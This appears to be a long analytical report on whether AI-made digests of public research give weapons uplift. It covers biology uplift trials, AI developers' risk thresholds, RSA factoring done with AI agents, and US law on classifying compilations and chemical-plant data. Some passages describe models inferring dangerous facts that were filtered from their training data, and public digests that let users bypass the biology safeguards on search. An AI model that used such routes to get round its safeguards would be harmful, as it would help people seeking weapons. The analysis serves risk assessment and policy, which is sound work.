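Trained biologists also seem to gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reports a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates planned responses to virology problems. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable.

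In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, however, Kevin Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a hazard they had not studied. Those who used AI did slightly worse than those who did not, partly because false statements from the models misled them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the task resembles working out the meaning of unfamiliar research from a digest, and it shows that a confidently worded summary can mislead a capable person.

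### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic sorts the chemical and biological abilities of its Claude models into two levels. A model at the first level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, placed the model below CB-2 but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model the same way. Opus 5.5 had not overcome several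 of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic wrote that these weaknesses limit its ability to replace "scarce human expertise".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a verdict of "below CB-2" in June may not mean quite the same thing as one in September.

The CB-1 verdicts are much stronger claims about novices than the laboratory trial's findings. The two don't conflict, because Anthropic was assessing models a year newer and has reason to be cautious when it decides which safeguards to apply. But a company can treat a model as dangerous without showing that novices who use it succeed in a laboratory, so these verdicts should not count as a second trial.

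Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again placed it below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had asked teams to use the model to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

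An estimate of 15 days, compared with 16 hours (two working days), implies that the teams worked about seven times as fast. But there was no comparison group, so the estimate is a guess. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did, which is some reason to distrust such guesses.

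The reports were also low in quality, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature but poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter. The model cited papers only loosely related to the problem and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

An AI monitor in late 2026 would probably gather papers quickly and thoroughly but explain their importance less well. A specialist could ignore the bad explanations and keep the good leads, but a novice could not tell the two apart.

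Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have met that threshold. He also doubts that this method will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens. His doubt is reasonable because a model that becomes a good judge of novelty would lose its main remaining weakness, and each new model has so far looked like a modest improvement on the last.

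### Inferring what no document states

Uplift trials mostly measure whether people can find and follow existing knowledge. A collection might also let its reader work out something that none of its parts states, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do this with their training data. They wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct a dangerous fact that its developer had deleted from the data, using hints in the remaining documents.

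In one of their five tasks, the researchers trained an existing model further on short statements, each giving the distance between a well-known city and an unnamed one that appeared only as a code. No single statement is enough to locate the unnamed city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which is correct.

After this training, the model could identify the unknown city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models learned from single flips whether a coin was biased, or described a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

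These were toy problems in which Treutlein and colleagues had put all the hints about one city into one set of documents. On the real internet, hints about a fact are scattered among billions of unrelated pages, and a model may never connect them. The experiment therefore shows what a model can infer after someone has gathered the hints, which is the job of a monitor.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later tested a related ability, explaining new text with a fact learned elsewhere. Researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of several invented chatbots but showed it none of their conversations. When it later saw replies typical of one chatbot, it could name the chatbot that would have written them. The paper reports this for at least one of the chatbots, so the ability was again patchy.

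An AI monitor also brings a great deal of knowledge from its training to the abstracts it reads. If it has collected only one half of a connection like Swanson's, it may supply the other half from memory and write the conclusion into its summary. The operator has to check the summary itself, because the dangerous sentence isn't in any of the sources and checking that they are all public won't catch it.

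### Material that filtering removes and a prompt restores

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dual-use biology out of a large training set and trained models on what remained. These models did much worse on the filtered topics but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods.

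The filtered models could still use the missing dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by the standards of 2026. Larger models are generally better at using what is in a prompt, so this weakness probably applies to them at least as much. The benefits of filtering are less certain to carry over, because larger models may also be better at reconstructing the missing facts from hints.

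The team that screened bioRxiv preprints suggested that developers use its flags to keep hazardous papers out of training data. But if the flags and their explanations are public, anyone can give them to a model trained without those papers and restore part of what the filtering removed. This is another reason to share such lists with developers privately.

A digest is also short enough for a model to read at once. If each abstract has 300 words, the hypothetical corpus of 50,000 papers contains 15 million words of abstracts, far more than a model can usually read at one time. The abstracts of the 200 flagged papers total 60,000 words, which a current model can read in a single prompt. The model can then compare every paper on the list with every other. Without the digest, it would first have to find those papers.

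The advantage is smaller if the model can search, because an agent with a search tool can go through a large corpus a little at a time, as the AI monitor did when it made the list. A digest adds most for readers whose AI system cannot search well or refuses to search for such material. The publicly available version of Mythos 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations must apply for access to the less restricted version. A public digest would let people skip the search, which is the step those safeguards are most likely to block.

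### A factoring record built from public parts

In September 2026, AI agents helped two engineers do something that had been possible in principle for years. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Decades ago, the company behind it published a series of challenge numbers so that people could test how hard this was. As of early September, the largest one publicly factored had 829 bits, a record set in 2020.

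On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a challenge number with 862 bits. Scientific American at first reported that his result seemingly involved no AI, though it mentioned conflicting accounts. Later reports credit Cognition's agent, Devin. Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored a number with 896 bits, and he writes in *RSA-896* (2026) that he did it with Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs).

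The year's results required no new mathematical idea, and the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes them as "faster engineering, not a math break". The theory, the software and the challenge numbers were all public. The remaining work was to fit them together and make the software run fast on modern hardware, and AI agents did both this work and the reading.

The engineers still needed a lot of equipment. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Keys in ordinary use today have 2,048 bits, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard. The practical danger is to older 1,024-bit keys, which Weis thinks many organizations with large numbers of GPUs could break.

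Factoring suits AI agents unusually well. The work is all done on computers, so an agent can try a change, measure the result and try again within minutes. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers. Biology experiments take days or weeks and can fail for reasons nobody can see. The RSA records are good evidence that AI can turn scattered public parts into a working whole when assembly is the main obstacle, but they don't show that assembly is the main obstacle in biology.

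### The argument from hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that the main obstacle in biology is laboratory skill rather than scattered knowledge. Much of this skill is tacit, which means that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. If the papers never contained that skill, even a good AI summary of them won't contain it. The low success rates in the laboratory trial fit this view.

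But many novices succeeded where this argument predicts they would fail. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, which students usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group did it without a mentor or AI. Hong and colleagues say that this challenges the usual assumption about tacit skill. Participants relied heavily on videos, which can show movements that a paper can only describe.

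Assembling DNA was harder than expected. The AI models made mistakes before the lab work began, so some of the difficulty came from a lack of correct information, which better models can supply. The trial doesn't show how much of it did, because participants could also fail in the lab.

The need for tacit skill also doesn't stop people who already have it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to the CBS News article *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Gounder (2026), a physician, counts five cases in the commentary *Anthropic report*. These cases show that people with training bring such questions to AI models, so a study of novices leaves out an important group. The cases don't establish that the scientists meant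 harm or that Claude's answers improved their work.

A lack of materials is harder to overcome. A digest can't supply equipment, money or a place to work. The trial provided all of these, so novices outside it would presumably succeed even less often than the 5 or 6% who did in the trial. This lowers the overall danger but doesn't eliminate the uplift. If a lack of materials stops nine out of ten people, with or without a digest, a digest that doubles the success rate of the rest still doubles the number who succeed.

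Sceptics are right that most of the large effects come from written tests, often run by the companies that sell the models, with a few experts as judges. Anthropic has published no outside assessment of its chemical and biological verdict on Mythos 5.1. People who are more worried are right that the main null result comes from a trial that would probably have missed a near doubling and that used models now badly out of date. The evidence against very large uplift for novices in mid-2025 is stronger than the evidence against uplift of any size for trained people in late 2026. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of AI uplift for experienced biologists.

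None of these studies tested a monitor's digest either. Participants used chatbots, which, unlike a digest, can answer follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings. The results may therefore overstate how much a digest helps someone who only reads it, though less so for someone who gives it to a chatbot. Researchers could safely measure what a digest adds by using a harmless subject. They could give two groups of biologists the same public papers and AI model, give one group a digest as well, and compare how quickly and how often each group reaches the right conclusion.

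## Secrecy law on compilations of unclassified information

US officials have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether a list of unclassified items can itself be classified. The current rules let them classify such a list under certain conditions, and courts have usually deferred to their decisions. Much of the dispute is about whether readers could have collected the items themselves, a question that a digest of public papers also raises.

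### The current rule

The rule on classification by compilation is section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, an online law casebook, reprints. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it meets two conditions:

- Together, the items reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards for secrecy.
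- The individual items do not already reveal it.

Under the usual standards, an authorized official can classify information only if they expect its release to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, officials must leave the information unclassified.

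Of the four things a collection can add, the rule best fits patterns and inferences. A list that only saves readers time would not qualify, because it reveals no new relationship.

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, quotes guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), a report for the Department of Energy. Under that guidance, compilations of unclassified items normally stay unclassified. There are exceptions where the secret is that the information is complete for its purpose, or that it represents an official evaluation. A government's list of worrying papers could have both features, since it would show which papers worry officials and suggest that they had found no others.

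Executive Order 13526 is still in force. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules for classification.

### The Technical Abstract Bulletins

The Pentagon's Technical Abstract Bulletins indexed research reports that scientists and contractors had written for it. The Pentagon issued the bulletins openly for several years, according to a later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which Quist published as a book chapter. The Pentagon then began to classify them because it believed the entries together revealed the direction of military research.

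One issue from July 1974 led to a lawsuit. The Pentagon had classified the issue as Confidential, the lowest of the three secrecy levels, although most of the reports it listed were unclassified. Staff had rewritten the titles of the classified reports so that no title gave away a secret.

The plaintiff had asked for the index under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Agencies may withhold properly classified records, but they must release any part they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Judge June Green (1976), in *Florence v. United States Department of Defense*, therefore ordered the Pentagon to disclose every unclassified entry. She did not decide whether the Pentagon had been right to classify the index as a whole. Since every title was unclassified, the Pentagon released the entire document.

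Under this reasoning, classification by compilation would have almost no effect on such requests, because an agency that must release every individually harmless item must also release any secret made up entirely of those items.

An appeals court rejected that reasoning 11 years later. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker peace organization, had asked for later bulletins, starting with all those from 1983. By then, each biweekly issue listed reports that were classified or had limited distribution, with details such as the title, author, date and contract number, and sometimes a summary. The bulletins left out Top Secret reports and any entry that was itself classified.

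The Pentagon argued that someone who read all the entries could infer where US weapons research was heading. If a project vanished from the bulletins, for example, it might have succeeded and become more secret. The AFSC replied that the Pentagon might equally have abandoned it, and a reader could not tell which. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, Judge Edward Becker (1987) was not persuaded, because a foreign government could still concentrate its spying on the projects that had vanished. He was right, because even if half of those projects were dead ends, the list would make the search much shorter.

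Becker also wrote that demanding every unclassified entry "essentially ignores the compilation theory", because the theory matters only for unclassified material. The AFSC had not challenged the theory itself, so the judges accepted it without hearing a full argument against it.

### Three ways a list can reveal more

Neither side had explained exactly how a list can reveal more than its separate entries, so Becker set out three possibilities. He did not claim the three were exhaustive.

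- **Order:** The sequence and dates of documents may show something that no single document does. An agency could remove the dates or shuffle the entries.
- **Number:** One, two or three entries would probably do little damage, but with enough of them a reader could guess the whole picture, as with an unfinished jigsaw puzzle. In principle, an agency could release entries up to that point. The judges did not want to say where it was and left this to the Pentagon.
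- **Related topics:** An expert might draw conclusions from seeing reports on related subjects side by side. This depends on how much each entry tells the reader, so removing the summaries might be enough.

The judges could not tell how many entries had summaries. The AFSC's expert, David Johnson, had reviewed four of the 26 bulletins from 1983 and said that "very few reports are summarized". Paul Robey, an official at the Pentagon's technical information center, reported that 9,083 of the year's 12,334 entries, or about 74%, had an abstract. But Robey's numbers came from a computer file whose contents changed over time. The center had kept no archive of the bulletins, and he did not say that the printed entries matched the file.

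Chance can't explain such a large difference. A footnote in the opinion estimates that Johnson reviewed about 475 entries, but this is the average for one bulletin, and four would contain about 1,900. If 74% of those had abstracts, he would have seen about 1,400. The printed bulletins probably left out many abstracts that were in the file, or the two men meant different things by an abstract. Johnson also said that most entries lacked a "full" abstract, which suggests that some had a shorter one.

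Johnson also stated that many of the entries appeared in much the same form in a government catalog available at public libraries. Becker thought there might be no problem if the entries had the same form and arrangement in both places. If the arrangement differed, readers might still learn something new from the bulletins.

The court accepted the Pentagon's theory but sent the case back to the lower court to settle these facts. Judge Garth dissented, arguing that the number of abstracts made no difference if the titles alone could reveal sensitive information. His objection is fair, since the majority had already found the Pentagon's concern about the number of entries reasonable. But the majority's caution still makes sense as a matter of evidence, because a reader learns much less from 12,334 titles alone than from the same titles with 9,083 summaries.

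No written opinion answered the questions about abstracts and the catalog. By the time the lower court took up the case again, the Pentagon had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The AFSC argued that this showed the Pentagon could separate the sensitive parts, and asked for the same information from the old issues. The court refused, according to the AFSC's lawyer, whom Quist consulted.

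### Presidential memoranda and Army readiness

The order of a list's entries was central to an earlier case. Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, asked for the titles of two series of presidential memoranda on foreign policy and defense that began in January 1969. No such lists existed, so Council staff drew them up. They then classified the lists as Secret, the middle classification level, including the titles that were not secret individually.

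Officials argued that the lists of titles would show foreign governments what had concerned the president and when. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), Judge Louis Oberdorfer agreed. He saw no reasonable way to "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still leave a list. But he left open the possibility of a later request for an edited list with the titles in scrambled order.

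Halperin objected that the lists would mislead foreign analysts because presidents make many decisions outside the memorandum system. Oberdorfer treated this as a difference of opinion about policy and deferred to the officials.

In the other case, *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), an appeals court considered a complete set of data rather than a sequence. Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, had asked for the Army's ratings of its major combat units. There were 672 ratings, four for each of 168 units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, although the Army claimed that this referred only to the raw data. The Army argued that the full set would reveal its overall ability to fight.

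The lower court ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because different people could have requested them one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed. It accepted the Army's assurance that officials would quickly detect such an attempt, and it gave their statements "the utmost deference", according to the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1982). Meanwhile, the Army had changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential.

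Assurances of this kind work only when requesters have to go through the agency. The Army could watch for a series of similar letters, which nobody can do with searches in a public database.

### The mosaic argument

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared intelligence work to making a mosaic, since analysts fit together thousands of pieces of information that look harmless. This mosaic argument can go further than classification by compilation. An agency can use it to withhold a single piece because someone else may already have the others.

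A federal court applied the argument to medical privacy in 1982. Someone had asked the Navy for the total quantities of prescription drugs it had dispensed to the office of Congress's physician. The records named no patients, but the judge allowed the Navy to withhold them, reasoning that the name of a drug could be the "missing link" for someone who already knew something about the health of a member of Congress. An appeal was pending when the Justice Department summarized the case.

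The mosaic argument is based on a real way of learning secrets, but it is very hard to refute. A requester cannot show that no foreign government holds the related facts, and almost any fact could be the last one needed to work out some secret. Classification by compilation is easier to check, at least in principle, because the official can see the whole set. But the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, has described it as a disputed policy that "lends itself to misuse" because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

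Appeals inside the government are also slow. ISOO's director reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 cases were waiting for the panel that hears final appeals. More than half had reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline.

### Quist's case against the doctrine

Quist argued that officials should never classify a compilation if all its parts, including their context, are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. He worried that needless secrecy costs money and that officials lose credibility when they try to protect what they obviously cannot. A Pentagon committee had taken a similar view in 1956, describing the classification of compilations as an "attempt to do the impossible".

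He argues that if officials don't protect the individual items, an adversary can gather them and make the same list, so classifying the government's copy protects nothing.

This argument is convincing when the items are easy to find, but many unclassified records are unpublished and sit in government files, so outsiders have to ask for them. The Army's ratings were such records, as were any bulletin entries not in the public catalog. Even with published items, an adversary has to know what to look for and spend time looking. Still, the argument applies strongly to biology preprints, which anyone can download and search.

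### Adding up harmless items

Quist also assigns a damage score of 1 to the release of a Confidential item, 100 to a Secret one and 10,000 to a Top Secret one. An unclassified item scores 0, so the total for any number of unclassified items is also 0.

The weakness is in rounding each item's damage to zero before adding. Officials may leave an item unclassified because they expect its release to do very little damage rather than none. If each of the 12,334 entries in the 1983 bulletins did 0.01 units of damage, the total would be about 123 units, enough for the Secret level on Quist's scale. The value of 0.01 is arbitrary, but the example shows that many items below a threshold can add up to a total far above it.

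Simple addition also misses harm that exists only in combination. For two items, A and B:

total harm = harm of A + harm of B + harm of having both

The last term can be large even if the first two are zero. For example, the distances revealed the unnamed city's location only when combined.

Some of Quist's own material also suggests that nearly harmless items can add up to a harmful total. He quotes a 1959 bulletin about production and shipping records, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear program. Each record covered such a small amount of material that it could be unclassified or carry a low classification, but enough of them together would reveal an important total. The commission told officials to classify enough individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. Quist considers this consistent with his rule, and it is, because the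 classification applies to individual records rather than to the compilation.

He also concedes that if officials weigh risks against benefits, the risks of several releases may add up while the benefits overlap. Suppose each of ten documents carries a risk of 2 and offers the public the same insight, worth 3. Releasing any one of them is worthwhile, but releasing all ten brings a risk of 20 for a benefit that is still 3.

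Quist even accepts adding up the scores of items that are already classified. In theory, he would make a compilation Secret if it held 100 different Confidential items, each with a score of 1. He doubts this would work in practice, because an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then know Secret information without having seen a Secret document.

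### The missile silo example

Quist's best objection to thresholds is that nobody can say where they are. Some Pentagon guides for communications equipment left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified a "substantially complete" list. Quist asks whether "substantially complete" means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. He also cites a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Officials would then have to decide whether to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499.

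Both questions have answers in a simple model, in which an attacker can destroy every silo whose location is known but will strike only if no more than ten of the 500 silos would survive. A list of 23 locations is useless to the attacker, because 477 silos would survive. The list becomes dangerous at 490 locations, when only ten silos would survive, so a list of 499 is as dangerous as the full list.

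Officials would not know the attacker's limit, so any line they drew would be partly a guess. But that uncertainty would not make 23 silos equivalent to 499. Officials could reasonably draw the line well below 490 and accept that they would sometimes be too strict.

However, the example does not refute Quist's point about the adversary. If anyone can learn the location of any silo by asking, an attacker can ask 500 times and compile the list. A threshold on lists then only makes the attacker do that work.

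### Dividing a secret into public parts

Under Quist's third premise, which nuclear officials call the keystone principle, nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one important piece must stay secret so that nobody can rebuild the picture. Quist concludes that if a list of unclassified items reveals a secret, officials should already have classified one or more of the items. The Army took this approach when it made the ratings for single units Confidential.

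This principle is sensible advice, because protecting an important piece stops everyone from completing the picture, while protecting a list affects only people who would have relied on it. But we can't assume officials have followed the principle, since they may not see how the pieces connect until after the pieces are public.

An agency cannot easily withdraw part of a compilation once that part is public. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency reclassify information that it has properly declassified and released only if it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. An agency could not realistically recover a paper that thousands of people have downloaded.

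The principle also requires much foresight. Quist tells officials to assume that a reader is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. Few readers fit that description in 1991. A language model with a search tool comes much closer, so officials who followed his advice today would have to classify more individual documents. Rejecting secret lists, as he recommends, therefore does not always lead to more openness.

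Quist suspected that the Pentagon was interested in compilations partly because its staff marked the classification of each paragraph separately, which made it easy to miss what the paragraphs revealed together. Nuclear officials at the Department of Energy did not mark their most sensitive documents this way, partly because the meaning of a paragraph depends on the others.

### What an expert adds

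Quist makes an exception for compilations to which the compiler adds something of substance. Examples are a technical handbook for which an expert has selected the reliable data and a review article in which an expert comments on earlier work. Ordinary compilations, such as an alphabetical directory or a table of distances between cities, could be prepared by a clerk. Under his exception, officials should judge the added information as they would any other and classify the compilation if the addition is secret or makes the rest secret.

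Quist considered a further exception for lists that took great effort to make, and rejected it. Officials sometimes classify scientific data because an adversary would need substantial resources to reproduce it, and he mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. But he thought this reason for classifying should apply only to work requiring scientific skill. The monitor's list in the earlier example saved 498 days of reading, or about two working years, so it would fall far short of the guideline even if the guideline covered such lists.

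Quist supports his distinction with copyright law, which protects an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves. The comparison helps tell the two kinds of compilation apart, but it is little help in judging danger, because copyright concerns who may profit from a work, and an unoriginal list can still be useful to an enemy.

The line between the two kinds is also less clear than he suggests. He says *Halperin* came out as it did because the dates and chronological order added substance to the titles. But a clerk can sort memoranda by date as easily as by name, and alphabetical order does not count as substance in his directory. The difference seems to depend on what the order reveals rather than on how much expertise the compiler needed.

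An AI monitor's output can fall on either side of this line. The bioRxiv team's text filter did clerical work, while GPT-4.1's scores and notes were closer to expert selection and comment. A summary that explains why several papers are worrying in combination clearly belongs with the expert work if that explanation does not appear in the papers.

Whether a summary contains correct information that its sources lack is now a better test than whether the compiler needed expertise, since a clerk with a chatbot can produce what looks like an expert review. Much of what a model writes would not count as such information because it is obvious or wrong.

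Quist's point about adversaries also applies here. If a public model can write the summary from public papers, an adversary can use the same model to reproduce it. Keeping the summary secret offers more protection when the summary depends on a model that others cannot use, on unpublished data, or on corrections by human experts.

### Private digests of published science

Section 1.7(e) applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. A private group's digest of published papers generally meets none of these conditions, however dangerous it is. The bioRxiv team could therefore post its scored list without checking whether the list revealed a relationship that the individual papers did not.

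Quist argued that the requirement also prevents officials from classifying their own compilations of unclassified items, because the government does not control the items the way it controls secrets. This reading is hard to reconcile with the order's wording, which treats ownership, production and control as alternatives. When agency staff compile a list, the government has produced it, even if every item comes from a library.

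If a government agency screened the same preprints, it could try to classify its own list. It would have to describe the expected damage, and the order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Even a valid classification would cover only the agency's list. The preprints would remain public, so anyone could run a similar search.

A private monitor that takes government funding may have duties under the order. A contractor or grantee that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Two research groups could therefore make nearly identical lists but have different duties because only one has a government contract.

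Nuclear weapons information is a partial exception. Quist notes that its legal category, Restricted Data, does not explicitly require government control, but adds that classifying such information would usually be futile if the government could not control its spread.

CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reported the Pentagon's request to Congress in July. The draft, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would let the defense secretary withhold certain sensitive but unclassified information if its release would reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs and the secretary found that the public interest did not outweigh the harm. The draft does not mention compilations or AI, and it covers only the Pentagon's own information, so it would not apply to a private digest of biology papers.

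### Language models and unclassified defense data

Worries about large collections of unclassified data predate language models. In July 2008, the chief of naval operations told Navy officials to consider classification by compilation when they updated their guides, because of the large volume of data on Navy networks and websites.

In February 2024, an audience member at a Pentagon conference asked Captain M. Xavier Lugo whether language models might combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal something classified. Lugo led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group for guiding its use of generative AI. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that people had already asked him this about five times that day.

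Lugo replied that he could not officially call it a problem yet, but he was fairly confident that it could happen. People could already combine unclassified data in this way, and he thought that models made it faster and drew on far more information. He gave the example of scattered details that together show where and when a military unit will be. He also doubted that anyone could trust a model's answer to be real, let alone know whether it was classified.

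His task force was writing a classification guide for language models, and he said he could not declare its mission complete without it. The task force was also supporting a team preparing guidelines for the whole government. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the guide.

Adam Klein (2024), a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, argued in *AI and Declassification* that foreign governments could train models on leaked, declassified and unclassified US documents and use them to guess what the US government had withheld. The models might detect habits of wording that human analysts miss. Most of the guesses could be wrong, but analysts would check them, and a few correct ones would justify the effort.

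Klein had no experiment to show how well this works, and the research on unnamed cities and biased coins gives his idea only limited support. His stronger argument is that a document that is safe against this year's models may not be safe against next year's.

Klein recommended that agencies test proposed releases by having their own models try to infer secrets from each document, alone and in combination with everything already released. This would apply Quist's advice about the well-informed reader. Klein opposed a large cut in what the government releases because he thought it would damage public trust.

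In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. The trial was to start within six months. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that officials wanted to replace a slow manual process with high error rates, and that the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper records.

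Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told the reporters that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions but might spread errors faster. Their article also notes that quicker declassification could give adversaries more pieces of information to infer secrets from. This could happen even if the system judged each individual document correctly.

A system like ACME could also help with the problem, because software might be able to compare each new document with everything the Pentagon has ever released, which no human reviewer can do. Neither Feinberg's memo, as Lawrence describes it, nor the Air Force's public notice mentions such a check.

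The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on declassification, discussed an Air Force briefing on ACME at a meeting on November 10. The board's blog post, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), does not give the members' conclusions.

If the trial succeeds, Feinberg's memo would make the system the single authoritative reference for all of the Pentagon's original classification decisions. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to give a concise reason whenever they classify something. A complete record of those decisions would therefore show what the Pentagon most wants to hide and why, even if each reason revealed little on its own.

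## Government registers of chemical plants and software flaws

Some registers of weak points work only if outsiders can use them, unlike the Pentagon's classification records, which can stay private. People who live near a chemical plant need to know what it might release, and security teams across Europe need to hear quickly when attackers are exploiting a flaw in common software. Both kinds of register would also help attackers. US officials therefore limit how much of the chemical register one person can see. The European Union has built a central store of reports about software flaws and lets officials delay sharing them.

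### Worst-case scenarios and the 1999 law

Under the Clean Air Act, US plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). As part of the plan, the company estimates how far a chemical could travel outside the plant in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance.

EPA designed the plans to be posted on the internet because it expected people who knew about a hazard to press the company to reduce it. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. EPA therefore posted the plans without the consequence sections, but anyone could still request those sections in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and put them online.

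Congress closed this route in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which exempted the consequence sections, and any EPA database made from them, from information requests for at least a year. In that time the government had to compare the risks and benefits of posting them and write a permanent rule. The resulting rule, the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), took effect on August 4, 2000.

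Critics of the rule pointed out that much of the information was already public. Some companies had described their worst case in the plan's summary, which EPA did post. Outsiders could also calculate the distances from public data, and a few organizations had published their own databases of scenarios.

The agencies accepted all of this but replied that some summaries gave every figure and others almost none, that outsiders' estimates were often wrong, and that the calculations took considerable effort and skill. Nobody had put reliable figures for all the plants in one place where a reader could search and compare them. Officials worried most that comparing the plants would help someone choose a target.

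A 1999 hearing of the House Committee on Commerce, *Internet Posting of Chemical “Worst Case” Scenarios*, was subtitled "A Roadmap for Terrorists". The agencies made the more modest claim that the scenarios would give an attacker some useful information but not everything they would need.

They also lacked the data to estimate how likely an attack was, or how many lives each policy would save or lose. They had two reasons for caution. A deliberate release would probably do much more damage than an accidental one, and posting the scenarios would raise the risk at once, while any safety improvements would take time. The second reason is a weaker argument for a permanent rule, since 26 years later those improvements would have had plenty of time to appear.

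### A limit on how many plants a person can look up

The rule requires at least 50 reading rooms nationwide, where anyone can read paper copies of the consequence sections for up to ten plants per calendar month, located anywhere in the country. Readers must show government photo identification, sign a sheet and certify that they have not exceeded the limit. They may take notes but not remove or mechanically copy anything. eCFR's *Public Access*, the rule's text in the government's online code of regulations, contained these limits in August 2026.

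Readers may also see the scenarios for every plant in the emergency planning district where they live or work, and for any plant outside it whose worst case could reach the district. These plants don't count toward the limit of ten. Officials chose that limit after finding that 82% of the counties with such plants had ten or fewer.

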